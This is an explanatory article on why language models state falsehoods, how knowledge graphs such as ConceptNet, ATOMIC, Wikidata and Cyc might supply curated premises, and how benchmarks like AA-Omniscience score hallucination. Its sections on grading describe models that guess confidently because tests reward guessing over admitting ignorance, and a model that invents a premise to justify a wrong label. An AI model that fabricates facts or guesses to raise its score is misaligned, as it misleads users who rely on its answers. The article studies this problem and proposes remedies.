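# Fabricated knowledge from language models, and curated commonsense graphs as an alternative

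## What generated knowledge, common sense and knowledge graphs are

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text and writes new text. Answering a question often requires background knowledge that the question leaves out. The model can supply that knowledge itself, but some of its statements are false and sound as plausible as the true ones. Researchers call these false statements hallucinations. One proposed remedy is to take the background knowledge from a knowledge graph, a store of facts that people have written or checked.

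Human readers fill in such knowledge without noticing, so the need for it is easy to miss. *Commonsense on Demand* (Jayaweera, Yanqui and Dorr, 2025) gives an example from a standard collection of sentence pairs based on photo captions. The premise is the caption "A woman with a green headscarf, blue shirt and a very big grin", and the hypothesis is "The woman has been shot". A program has to decide whether the premise supports the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open, a task known as natural language inference. The caption doesn't mention guns or wounds, but a typical reader still concludes that nobody has shot her. The missing premise is that gunshot victims tend to show pain or injury and rarely grin. This rule has exceptions, but the correct answer is based on what a typical reader would infer and doesn't require proof.

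A system can get the missing premise in three ways. The simplest is to leave it implicit. The model receives the two sentences and returns a label, using whatever it has learned about guns and grins without stating it. When Jayaweera and colleagues tested this, they also asked for a one-sentence explanation, but their format put the label first, so the explanation may not describe how the model reached the label.

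Alternatively, the model writes the premise out. Jayaweera and colleagues did this in two steps. They first showed the model the pair and asked for the commonsense knowledge that connects the two sentences. They then gave the model the pair and its reply in a new session, with no memory of the first, and asked it to choose the label. They call the reply an "axiom", although it is an everyday generalisation without the certainty of a mathematical axiom. A more neutral term for a sentence of background knowledge that a model uses as a premise is "knowledge statement". A knowledge statement written by a model is generated knowledge.

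The remaining way is to look the premise up. A program picks out words such as "grin" and "shot", fetches their entries from a knowledge graph and passes them to the model. Several earlier systems worked roughly like this. Jayaweera and colleagues object that such systems cannot guarantee that the facts they fetch are relevant to the given pair, and one of the systems depended on keywords marked by hand. A graph's compilers write general entries in advance, so a look-up for the grinning woman might return one entry linking smiles to happiness and another linking bullets to wounds. The model would still have to connect the two.

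Whether a model leaves the premise implicit or writes it out, it depends on what it has learned. A model produces text one word, or piece of a word, at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next word from the text so far, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. During pre-training, developers have the model predict the next word across an enormous collection of documents, and an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers inside the model, called parameters, to make the right word more probable. Fine-tuning then adjusts the same parameters so that the model answers questions and follows instructions instead of just continuing a document. Neither stage produces a list of facts. *Large Language Models and Knowledge Graphs* (Pan, Razniewski and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "parametric knowledge" for what the parameters hold, in contrast to the explicit knowledge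 in a text or a database, which a person can open, read and correct.

### Common sense and facts about particular things

Commonsense knowledge is general knowledge of how everyday things, people and events behave. Ilievski, Oltramari and colleagues (2021), in *Dimensions of Commonsense Knowledge*, add that people usually leave it out when they speak or write because they assume everyone else has it too. For example, a caption writer does not mention that a grinning woman is unhurt. These omissions make commonsense knowledge hard to collect from text.

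By contrast, an entity fact, such as someone's birthday or citizenship, concerns one particular person, place or thing. In *Commonsense Knowledge in Wikidata*, Ilievski, Szekely and Schwabe (2020) count the fact that houses have rooms as common sense, but not the fact that the Palace of Versailles has 700 rooms. They also exclude specialist knowledge, such as the presence of cholesterol in cell membranes, but include the fact that a wheel is part of a car.

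Where a model should get its premises depends on whether they are entity facts or common sense. An entity fact usually has one right answer, and somebody has usually recorded it. A reader can't work out how many rooms Versailles has just by thinking, so a record with a source is very useful. Such records are most useful for long-tail entities, which are people, places or things that little has been written about, because the model had little text about them to learn from.

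No comparable record exists for the rule about gunshot victims. The usual automatic methods of checking a model's statements compare them with a trusted reference, and as Jayaweera and colleagues point out, commonsense statements seldom have one. But almost any adult can judge the rule on sight. Finding a rule that fits the case is harder, and a model given the two sentences can at least write one for them. An argument for curated facts that is strong for birthdays may therefore be weak for commonsense rules like this one.

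### Knowledge graphs

Pan, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Large Language Models and Knowledge Graphs*, define a knowledge graph as a collection of triples. A triple (h, r, t) is a single fact with a head, a relation and a tail, for example (knife, UsedFor, cutting). If E is the set of things the graph covers and R is the set of relations, the graph is a subset of E × R × E that contains only the combinations its makers assert. In a drawing of the graph, the things are nodes, and each triple is an arrow from head to tail, labelled with its relation. A curated graph is one whose contents people wrote or checked before use, though it can still contain errors.

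Three graphs come up again and again in this debate, and they hold quite different things.

**ConceptNet** is a graph of everyday concepts, with triples such as (dog, HasA, tail). *ConceptNet 5.5* (Speer, Chin and Havasi, 2016) describes it as covering ordinary words and phrases and deliberately leaving named entities to other projects. It grew out of Open Mind Common Sense, which gathered statements from the public. The 2016 version had over 21 million links, but 18.1 million of these came from Wiktionary, a free online dictionary, and are the main reason for the graph's large vocabulary in many languages. Triples such as (car, UsedFor, driving) come more from Open Mind Common Sense and from online games that collect common knowledge.

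A node in ConceptNet normally represents a word with all its meanings. For example, "lead" has a single main node despite its several senses. If "shot" works the same way, its node covers the gunshot, the photograph and the injection, so a lookup for a question about a woman in a photograph could also return facts about gunshots and injections.

**ATOMIC** covers events and the people in them, in if-then form. Sap, Le Bras and colleagues (2018), in *ATOMIC*, took 24,000 common event phrases from stories, books and similar texts and replaced the people in them with "PersonX" and "PersonY". They then paid online workers to write, in their own words, what probably came before and after each event, such as why PersonX did it, what PersonX needed to do beforehand and how others would react. This produced 877,000 triples, including (PersonX pays PersonY a compliment, oEffect, PersonY will smile),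 where "oEffect" marks an effect on someone other than PersonX. This triple is about the closest of the published samples to the grinning woman, but it gives a reason for a smile and doesn't mention gunshots. Sap and colleagues preferred paid workers to automatic extraction because written text gives a skewed picture of everyday life, a problem that makes common sense hard to collect in general.

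**Wikidata**, a sister project of Wikipedia that anyone can edit, mostly covers named entities. Wikimedia Deutschland's *Wikidata & Wikibase* reports over 120 million items and more than 24,000 volunteers working on them. A typical triple, from Wiki Education's training module *Statements and qualifiers*, is (Douglas Adams, educated at, St John's College). The Signpost (2026), a newspaper for Wikipedia's editors, reports that records of scholarly articles make up about a third of the items and are now kept separate from the main graph.

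Wikidata also contains some common sense. When Ilievski, Szekely and Schwabe filtered it for general knowledge about well-known concepts, they kept about 106,000 links, a small part of Wikidata. Roughly two thirds of those links only assign a thing to a class, such as a saxophone to woodwind instruments. The 2021 survey by Ilievski and colleagues shows how differently the three graphs represent food. ConceptNet records that food can go rotten, ATOMIC records that a person who bakes bread goes on to eat food, and Wikidata lists mouthfeel as a quality of food.

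Supporters of curated knowledge value Wikidata mainly for its provenance, the record of where a fact came from. Vrandečić and Krötzsch (2014) explain in *Wikidata* that each statement can carry references to its sources, and that contributors may enter conflicting claims. For example, the graph can hold the population of Rome that the city published in 2011 next to an estimate from the national statistics institute, each with its date and source. Contributors can also enter a value as unknown, such as the day the writer Ambrose Bierce died. References are optional in practice, and in August 2014 about 23 million of 43 million statements had one. Grounding means tying a model's statements to an outside source that people can inspect, whether a graph or a document.

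### Contradicting a text and contradicting the world

The meaning of "hallucination" has changed. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace the word to machine translation research, where it meant a translation unrelated to the original. Summarisation researchers then applied it to anything in a summary that the document did not support, even if it was true. As people began asking models questions without supplying a document, the word came to cover false statements about the world.

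*Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) distinguishes failures of faithfulness, in which the output contradicts a text the model was given, from failures of factuality, in which it contradicts facts about the world. In an example of the first, a news article reports that a company's revenue of $2.1 billion fell short of analysts' expectations, but the model's summary says the company exceeded them. In an example of the second, a user asks who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature without supplying a text, and the model names Haruki Murakami instead of Jon Fosse.

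Suppose a passage gives Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street, and a model asked where Holmes lives replies that he is fictional and has no real address. Liu and colleagues note that the reply is true even though it contradicts the passage. They conclude that anyone counting hallucinations has to specify what they treat as the truth. That seems right, because otherwise either a system that always follows its documents or one that corrects them could appear to hallucinate more.

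Fabrication is the narrower case in which the model invents a fact, a source or a rule. Alansari and Luqman give the example of an answer that names Sarah Collins as the first person to travel to Mars, in 2022. A knowledge graph is a remedy for fabrication. It helps less with misreading and gives the model more chances to misread, because each fact from the graph is another text the model can contradict. As an example of misreading, Liu and colleagues imagine a model that answers that the capital of Freedonia is Freedstadt, even though the system retrieved a document stating that Freedonia is a fictional country with no real capital.

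### Trust, and why a false premise can do more harm than a false answer

People trust a system when they believe its answers or act on them without checking. A system is trustworthy to the extent that it is right and warns users when it may be wrong. Either trust or trustworthiness can increase without the other. A list of impressive sources may make users more confident in a system whose answers are no better than before, and a system may improve while its users still doubt it. The useful goal is appropriate reliance, which means accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones. A questionnaire about how much people trust a system cannot measure appropriate reliance.

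Premises matter here because they make an answer look reasoned. Natural language inference should leave little room for invention, since Alansari and Luqman observe that hallucination is less common when a model only has to choose from a few fixed options. Asking the model to write a premise first gives it a chance to invent something. Jayaweera and colleagues report a case in which a woman stands behind a girl and helps her with an experiment, and the hypothesis is that a mother is helping her child. Without a written premise, the model correctly answered that the description leaves the matter open. When asked for a premise, it wrote, roughly, that a mother is typically a woman who helps her child, and concluded from this that the woman was the girl's mother.

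The statement "mothers help their children" is close to true. The mistake is to infer from it that a woman who helps a child is the child's mother. A reader who agrees with the statement may well accept that conclusion without checking it.

An outright false premise is even harder to catch by following the reasoning. If a model wrote, about the woman in the headscarf, that gunshot victims commonly grin from shock, it would be sensible to answer that she may have a bullet wound. Someone checking that inference would find nothing wrong with it, but the answer "she has been shot", given without the premise, would look absurd next to the caption. A false rule also causes more mistakes than a false answer, because it produces one every time someone applies it.

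A written premise can at least be inspected, unlike an implicit one. Whether inspection helps depends on the reader and the subject. Most people would doubt the premise about grinning gunshot victims, but very few would notice a wrong number of rooms at Versailles.

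## Why language models state falsehoods, and how often they do so now

The best-developed explanation of why models state falsehoods is statistical. Pre-training produces a model that guesses when it lacks a fact, and the tests that developers use afterwards score guesses higher than admissions of ignorance. This explanation works best for facts such as birthdays and less well for rules such as the one about gunshot victims.

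### Facts that appear only once

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai was born in the autumn. They also asked three popular models for the title of Kalai's dissertation, and each gave a different wrong title.

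Other facts about a person don't predict their birthday. A model trained on thousands of birthdays can write a plausible one for anybody, but it gets a particular person's right only if the training text contained the date or by chance, about once in 365 tries.

Any model that gives every possible sentence some chance of appearing will sometimes produce a false one, so we need no theory to explain why hallucinations occur at all. Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) estimates how many to expect from a model that predicts text well, even under ideal conditions. It uses Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed.

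Suppose a small collection of texts mentions birthdays ten times: Albert Einstein's five times, a footballer's three times, and two other people's once each. Two of the ten mentions are one-offs, so Turing's method estimates a 20% chance that the next mention will concern somebody new. A model may have memorised the birthdays of the two people mentioned once. One-offs matter because a collection with many of them has probably missed many other people altogether.

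A model that imitates its training text well will state birthdays for unfamiliar people about as often as that text does, but it has no basis for the dates. Its hallucination rate on such facts should therefore be at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model (one that has only been pre-trained) to get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. Large models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, which appears many times.

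*Innovation* (2026), a later theoretical paper, sets out the assumptions behind the estimate. The main one, called Regular Facts, is that every statement missing from the training text is equally likely to be true. Kalai and Vempala also considered a weaker version, in which a statement's chance of being true may differ from the average by up to a fixed factor. Without a further assumption about probabilities, the bound guarantees only that the hallucination rate is at least zero once the training text contains more than |U|/K − 1 items, where |U| is the number of unseen statements and K describes how sparse facts are.

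### From judging statements to writing them

Kalai and colleagues reach the same result with a more general argument that also covers spelling mistakes and miscounted letters. They compare writing a valid statement with judging whether a given statement is valid, and prove that a model that would judge badly must also write badly.

Divide all plausible statements into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. (E here has nothing to do with the E used earlier for the contents of a knowledge graph.) The judging test draws half its items from the training text, which the proof assumes to be free of errors, and half at random from E. The language model can serve as the judge, because it gives each statement x a probability p̂(x). If p̂(x) is above 1/|E|, the statement counts as accepted, and otherwise as rejected. Call the share of the test that this judge gets wrong err_iiv, where "iiv" stands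 for "Is-It-Valid", and call the share of the model's own output that falls in E err. Then:

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The model's rate of false output is at least twice its rate of misjudgement, minus two corrections. The first, |V|/|E|, is the ratio of valid statements to errors, which is tiny for birthdays. The second, δ, measures miscalibration by comparing the total probability that the model gives to the statements it accepts with their total probability in the training text.

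The bound follows from the two ways the judge can fail, which are accepting an error and rejecting a valid statement. The judge accepts an error only when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, so the model will sometimes write that error. If the judge rejects many valid statements, the model gives too little probability to true text. A model's probabilities must add up to one, so the missing probability goes to errors, apart from the amounts that the two corrections cover. The factor of 2 arises because valid statements and errors each make up half of the judging test.

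For example, suppose a model knows the answer to 80% of a set of birthday questions and has never come across the people in the other 20%. Suppose also that such questions are always answered in the training text, so the model has not learned to decline. It then gives each date an equal probability of 1/365 for an unfamiliar person. Each person has 364 wrong dates, so the cut-off for accepting a date is 1/364, slightly more than 1/365. When the model judges whether dates are correct, it therefore rejects every date for an unfamiliar person, including the right one. Right dates make up half of the test, so the model misjudges half of the items about unfamiliar people, or 10% of all items.

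Each question has two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", and the version of the bound for questions subtracts 2/364, or about half a percentage point. With δ at zero, the bound is 2 × 10% − 0.5% = 19.5%. The model's actual error rate is 20% × 364/365, or about 19.9%, so the bound is nearly exact in this case.

All of this requires δ to be small, meaning that the model must be well calibrated. Calibration here is a condition on the probabilities the model gives to text, checked at a single cut-off, and is weaker than the usual condition on a model's stated confidence. Kalai and colleagues argue that pre-training more or less guarantees it. If a model gave too much probability to the statements above the cut-off, scaling those probabilities down by one factor would improve its predictions, and training tends to make such simple improvements. This is consistent with OpenAI's finding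 that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pre-training.

For facts with no pattern at all, Kalai and colleagues also give a version that depends on the number of training examples, N. With a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| is now the number of wrong answers to each question (the smallest such number, if it varies). The singleton rate sr is the number of questions that occur exactly once with an answer, divided by N. For birthdays with sr = 20%, δ = 0 and N = 100 million, the bound comes to about 18%. With only 10,000 examples the third term alone is about 90%, and the formula guarantees nothing. Kalai and colleagues also show that a calibrated model can get its error rate down to about the singleton rate, so nobody could prove a much higher bound for this case.

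Models make errors when they lack facts, but also when they are a poor fit for the task. When asked in ten separate trials how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered either two or three. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly found one. Kalai and colleagues suspect that models miscount partly because they process the word in chunks such as "EEP" rather than as single letters. Models can also err because their training text contains errors or because a question is unlike anything in that text. For example, some models may answer incorrectly when asked whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier.

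### Why later training keeps the habit of guessing

After pre-training, developers could in principle train a model not to guess. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this, because most of them give one point for a right answer and zero for anything else. "I don't know" therefore earns the same as a wrong answer, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it.

Suppose a 100-question test gives one point for each correct answer and none for a wrong answer or a refusal. One model answers 60 questions correctly and declines the other 40. A second model answers the same 60 correctly and guesses at the rest, with a one-in-four chance of being right each time. On average, 10 of its guesses are right and 30 are wrong, so it ranks above the first model, 70 to 60, despite its false answers. Kalai and colleagues prove that under this kind of grading, declining is never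 the best reply, whatever the model's beliefs about the right answer.

Kalai and colleagues then looked at ten widely used benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. Nine mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, and judging by its instructions, admitting ignorance could score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination. They conclude that adding a few special tests for hallucination will not be enough while the main tests keep rewarding guesses.

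Their proposed fix is to choose a confidence threshold t, state it in the instructions, and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A right answer still earns one point and "I don't know" earns zero. If p is the model's chance of being right, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints 2 here, apparently by mistake, since a penalty of 2 matches a threshold of two thirds.) A model that is 80% sure can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer. At 70% it can expect 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points and should decline, and at exactly 75% it makes no difference. In the example with 100 questions, the rival would now score 60 + 10 − 90 = −20 if it went on guessing, while the model that declined would still have 60.

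Some human exams have worked like this, including India's JEE and older versions of the American SAT. Hallucination researchers had also tried penalties before. Kalai and colleagues want the threshold stated in the instructions because a hidden penalty forces developers to guess how cautious a model should be. They also want the rule added to mainstream tests that developers already compete on, such as SWE-bench, which grades software repairs. Their proposal leaves open how much less useful a model becomes when it declines more often.

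### A test that penalises wrong answers

One widely reported test, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), already deducts points for errors. It is designed to measure whether a model can recall facts and whether it declines to answer when it doesn't know them. The test belongs to Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, and covers more than 40 topics in areas such as law, health, business and software engineering.

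The test gives three main figures, which are easy to confuse. Suppose a model faces 100 questions, gets 60 right and 10 wrong, and declines 30. Its accuracy is 60%. Its net score is 60 − 10 = 50, which follows the penalty rule with t = 0.5. For the hallucination rate, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* divides the wrong answers by all the questions the model did not get right, including partial answers and refusals. The rate here is 10 out of 40, or 25%, although the model answered only 10% of all the questions wrongly. It measures how often a model answers wrongly when it should have declined.

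Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), from late October, gives a hallucination rate of 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It gives 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The table also shows the share of all questions that each model answered wrongly, where other published figures allow the calculation.

| Model | Right, share of all questions | Wrong, share of all questions | Hallucination rate | Net score |
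|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | about 2% | 4% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | about 5% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | about 17% | 50% | 48 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 22% | about 70% | 46 |

The figures marked "about" are calculated from published figures, so rounding affects them. A hallucination rate of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 means that it answered roughly one question in six incorrectly.

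Claude Fable 5.1 gave the most correct answers and also the most wrong ones. Gemini 4 Argon gave far fewer correct answers but almost no wrong ones, and the two have the same net score. Which one is better depends on how much harm an error does. If the same answers lost three points for each mistake, as they would at t = 0.75, Argon would score about 42 and Fable 5.1 about 2. Fable 5.1 might decline to answer more often, though, if the instructions stated that penalty.

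A low hallucination rate doesn't show that a model can answer questions correctly, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. In an earlier set of results from Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%.

Models have improved a good deal on this test. When Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced it in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. The net scores in the table are far above zero, even though the questions are now harder. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy or were already public, added new ones and corrected faulty ones. These changes lowered most models' scores, so older scores are not directly comparable. On the older questions, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) reported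 a hallucination rate of 54% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, down from 60% for the model it replaced, while accuracy rose by eight points.

Accuracy is still rising with the newest models. In mid-November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first for accuracy and GPT-6.2 Astra second. Artificial Analysis' overall ranking gives accuracy a weight of 10% and avoiding hallucination 5%. This is still a step towards what Kalai and colleagues asked for, because a mainstream ranking now takes some account of wrong guesses.

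### Objections and limits

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is not inevitable, though the statistical account can make it seem so and several writers have argued that it is. They describe a system that would never hallucinate because it would answer only from a database of fixed questions and answers and a calculator, and reply "I don't know" to everything else. This system escapes the bound because it is badly calibrated as a model of text, and it would be of little use outside its database. Kalai and colleagues also cite work by other theorists showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training text must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output.

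A more serious problem is that the bound applies to base models, while most people use models that have had further training. For those models, the account relies on the argument about grading. The survey of ten benchmarks shows that guessing improves expected scores on most of them, but it doesn't measure how much of the guessing in today's models results from this. A direct test would train two copies of a model, one with a penalty for errors and one without, and compare them. Developers also don't have to train their models on the scoring rules of public tests, and Kalai and colleagues themselves cite training methods based on human feedback that have reduced hallucination.

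In the October figures, the hallucination rates of models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on AA-Omniscience run from 4% to about 70%. The three companies compete on many of the same public tests, but an incentive they share can't explain that gap, so their own choices in training probably matter a great deal. The figures also suggest that a capable model doesn't have to guess half the time when it lacks an answer. Gemini 4 Carbon answered ten percentage points more of the questions correctly than Gemini 4 Argon but also had a higher hallucination rate, so knowing more facts did not by itself make the model more careful when it lacked an answer.

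The theory also simplifies what counts as an error. It treats a biography with one wrong date the same as one that is entirely invented, and it leaves out misunderstandings, such as an answer about mobile phones to someone who meant landlines. Kalai and colleagues expect error rates to be higher than the bound because real training text contains mistakes and because most facts can be phrased in many ways.

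Kalai and colleagues note that search has reduced hallucination in several studies, but that right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess when the search doesn't produce a confident answer. The same should hold for a knowledge graph. A model doesn't have to guess a person's birthday if the graph lists it, but when the birthday is missing, the grading still rewards a guess.

### Errors on questions that a model can answer

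A model cannot know a birthday it has never seen, but models also make mistakes about things they can get right. Kalai and colleagues cite 2022 research by Kadavath and others, among other work, as showing that a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text, carry signals of whether its answer is accurate and how uncertain it is. Researchers have also detected hallucinations by looking for inconsistencies between a model's answers to related questions. Both findings suggest that a model contains some information about a likely error even when its answer shows no sign of doubt.

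Such signals may track how easily the model recalls a claim more closely than whether the claim is true. Pre-training teaches a model to predict its training text, where a popular misconception can appear as often as a fact. The model would then recall both equally easily, and a signal based on recall would not separate them. A check on the model's internal state might therefore catch an invented birthday but miss a widely believed falsehood. This is an inference from how pre-training works, but Kalai and colleagues note that models repeat errors from their training text, and that later training reduces some of these errors, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

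Further training on the missing facts is not a simple cure either. Kalai and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Gekhman and others in which fine-tuning a model on new information lowered its hallucination rate at first but raised it later.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that Google released in November 2026, provides recent evidence that models are unreliable on easy questions. It has 544 elementary prompts, some with images, in families of four closely related variants. One prompt shows coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models to compare their best performance with what they could do every time.

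The top five models got 96% to 98% of the prompts right on a single try, and could solve every family of prompts when given four tries. But their average fell to 85.8% when a family counted only if the model succeeded consistently across repeated tries and related variants. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the best result, 92.4%, to GPT-6.2 Astra. Across all 18 models, the gap between best and consistent performance ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. Most of the strongest models' remaining failures on this test therefore come from inconsistency rather than a lack of ability.

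Kelly and colleagues kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four tries. The exam therefore over-represents questions that models get wrong, and these percentages are not error rates for easy questions in general. They are not hallucination rates either, because 73% of the wrong answers were mistakes in reading images. Only 16 of the 544 prompts test commonsense and physical reasoning, such as how gravity works, so the exam gives little indication of how often a model invents an everyday rule.

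### What the theory implies for common sense

Kalai and colleagues derived their sharpest result for facts with no pattern, and applying it to common sense is an inference. In their model, each question has one right answer, drawn at random and independently of the others, so knowing a thousand birthdays doesn't help with the next one. But a language model trained on many stories in which injured people cry out or clutch a wound can reasonably predict that a gunshot victim will do the same, even if no sentence in its training text states the rule. So the share of everyday rules that appear only once in the text should not set a minimum error rate, as it does for birthdays.

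The assumption of Regular Facts fails for the same reason. The training text may contain neither the statement that gunshot victims usually need a doctor nor the statement that they usually grin. The first is more likely to be true, and a model can infer this from what it has learned about injuries.

The general bound still applies, but it may be weak when a model writes rules freely. Its first correction, |V|/|E|, is the ratio of valid statements to errors. A person has one birthday and 364 wrong dates, so the ratio is small. But a pair of sentences about a grinning woman may have dozens of acceptable rules and about as many bad ones. If the two sets were the same size, the ratio would be 1 and the bound would guarantee nothing. Rules with exceptions are also harder to classify as valid or invalid.

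The theory is more informative when the model has to choose a label, as in natural language inference. For questions with C options and exactly one right answer, Kalai and colleagues show that the error rate is at least 2(1 − 1/C) times the lowest misjudgement rate a model of that type can reach. Natural language inference has three labels, so the factor is 4/3. If models of a given type could not get their misjudgement rate below 15%, for example, at least 20% of their labels would be wrong. This bound depends on how well a model can generalise, not on how many times it has seen a particular fact.

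The main risk for commonsense rules is probably that written text is skewed, which is why Sap and colleagues paid people for ATOMIC's entries. A model that matches such text perfectly could still misjudge what is normal. More text of the same kind would not fix this, though it would eventually supply many of the birthdays that a model lacks.

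## The case for taking knowledge from a curated graph

Supporters of curated knowledge think a system shouldn't depend on a model's memory for a premise it could look up. A program that looks for a birthday in a graph either finds a date or finds nothing, whereas a model may guess. Everyday rules need a different argument, because people seldom write them down. Supporters propose that people write these rules down on purpose, in a form a computer can use.

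### Cyc and hand-written rules

The first large-scale attempt was Cyc, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began in 1984. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023), Lenat and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of language models, estimate that the work took about 2,000 person-years over four decades. Cyc's staff wrote tens of millions of statements by hand and checked each one before entering it. Almost all of them are general rules, since a program can look up most particular facts elsewhere.

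To find rules worth writing, the staff study ordinary sentences and ask what the writer expected readers to know. For example, if somebody leads a horse into a barn while "its head" is still wet, readers know that "its" refers to the horse, but if "its roof" is still wet, they know it refers to the barn, because horses have heads, and barns have roofs but no heads. The staff then make each rule as general as they can, for example by extending it from horses to all animals, and record the exceptions separately. This greatly reduces the number of rules they have to write. It would take about a hundred million rules to distinguish 10,000 kinds of living things from one another individually, starting with a rule that a moose is not a mouse, but Cyc does it with a single rule about the biological classification of species.

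Lenat and Marcus argue that text from the internet can't replace commonsense knowledge written down by people. A web search on whether people believe that cats can breathe returns millions of pages about related questions but none about that one, because nobody needs to be told. The argument is weaker than it looks, since a model can infer some rules that no text states. Still, the gaps in online text are a reason to pay people to write down obvious facts.

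A worked example from Lenat and Marcus is close to the case of the grinning woman. A person sees their daughter take her first step. Is that person smiling? Cyc can answer from six rules:

- People love their children.
- A person's daughter is one of their children.
- Taking one's first step is a significant accomplishment.
- Anyone who sees an event knows who did what.
- Finding out that a loved one has accomplished something significant makes a person happy.
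- People smile when something makes them happy.

Cyc stores rules like these in formal logic. The first becomes (∀x)(∀y) ((is-a(x, Person) ∧ parent(x, y)) ⇒ loves(x, y)), which means that a person who is the parent of y loves y. To prove that the person is smiling, the program assumes the opposite and combines the rules with the facts of the situation, two statements at a time. The daughter is one of the person's children, so the person loves her. The person saw the step, so they know that she took it and are therefore happy and smiling. This contradicts the assumption, so the program rejects it. The list of inferences also explains why the program reached its conclusion.

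Each step follows strictly from the rules, but the rules have exceptions, so Lenat and Marcus call the result an argument rather than a proof. If each of the six rules held in 95% of cases, independently of the others, all six would hold in only about 74%. Cyc also looks for opposing arguments and usually gives priority to the more specific one. For example, most Spaniards speak Spanish at home, but if Fred lives in a city where most residents speak Basque, Cyc concludes that he probably speaks Basque.

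Lenat and Marcus want a trustworthy system to be able to answer "Why is that?" repeatedly until it reaches basic premises, and to give the source of each one. Cyc keeps such a record for every argument. They propose using Cyc to reject a language model's false statements, explain its true ones, or generate millions of everyday truths for models to learn from. As of 2023, these proposals had received little testing. When Cyc's team asked GPT-3, an early language model, to translate a question about touching a blue object into Cyc's logic, the translation wrongly represented a calendar date as touching the object.

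They also acknowledge that Cyc often lacks the knowledge it needs and runs too slowly. Its general method for deriving conclusions ran out of time on more than a million queries in a row, and the team eventually switched it off. Cyc now relies on over 1,100 specialised methods, such as one that works out whether Austin is in the Milky Way. According to *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025), Cyc had a lukewarm reception outside Cycorp, the company that owns it, possibly because outsiders could not freely use it.

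Cyc also differs from a knowledge graph made of triples. It began as something similar, but its developers found they needed a richer language. A rule about any parent and any child requires variables, which a plain triple such as (dog, HasA, tail) lacks. ATOMIC's placeholders, PersonX and PersonY, partly serve as variables. Lenat and Marcus dismiss simpler languages, including knowledge graphs, as "baby-talk". Their argument therefore supports curated knowledge in general more than the graphs that most current systems use.

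### The 2025 call for a public resource

In 2025 more than 50 researchers met at a conference workshop to discuss what should come after Cyc. *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues, 2025) sets out their conclusions. It calls for a public store of "trusted and verified knowledge" that anyone could use and that a non-profit foundation would create or manage. Its 32 authors include Denny Vrandečić, who also co-wrote the paper that introduced Wikidata.

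Chaudhri and colleagues define a knowledge resource as a body of curated knowledge that people can examine and verify. It can include logical rules, models of cause and effect, or even sentences in unambiguous English. They think curated knowledge works better than learning from data when the rules are available, or when a task demands accuracy and transparency. Calculating income tax is a good example because the rules are written down and a taxpayer may need to show which ones applied. Another of their examples, that people easily beat chatbots at basic arithmetic, relies on 2023 research and is out of date.

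Like Lenat and Marcus, they find triples too limited. A drug may increase a gene's activity in one context and reduce it in another, and a single triple linking the drug to the gene leaves out the context. Wikidata records that Stokes' theorem is a "generalization of" Green's theorem, but the link doesn't explain how one generalises the other. The new resource would use a richer language, attach a source to each piece of knowledge and record the circumstances in which it holds.

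Chaudhri and colleagues suggest that a language model could draft the entries, interview experts and translate documents into logic, so that people don't have to write everything by hand again. People would set the goals and check the results. The researchers want programmers to be able to install a module of knowledge as easily as other software, and they suggest language models as one of the first applications for the resource.

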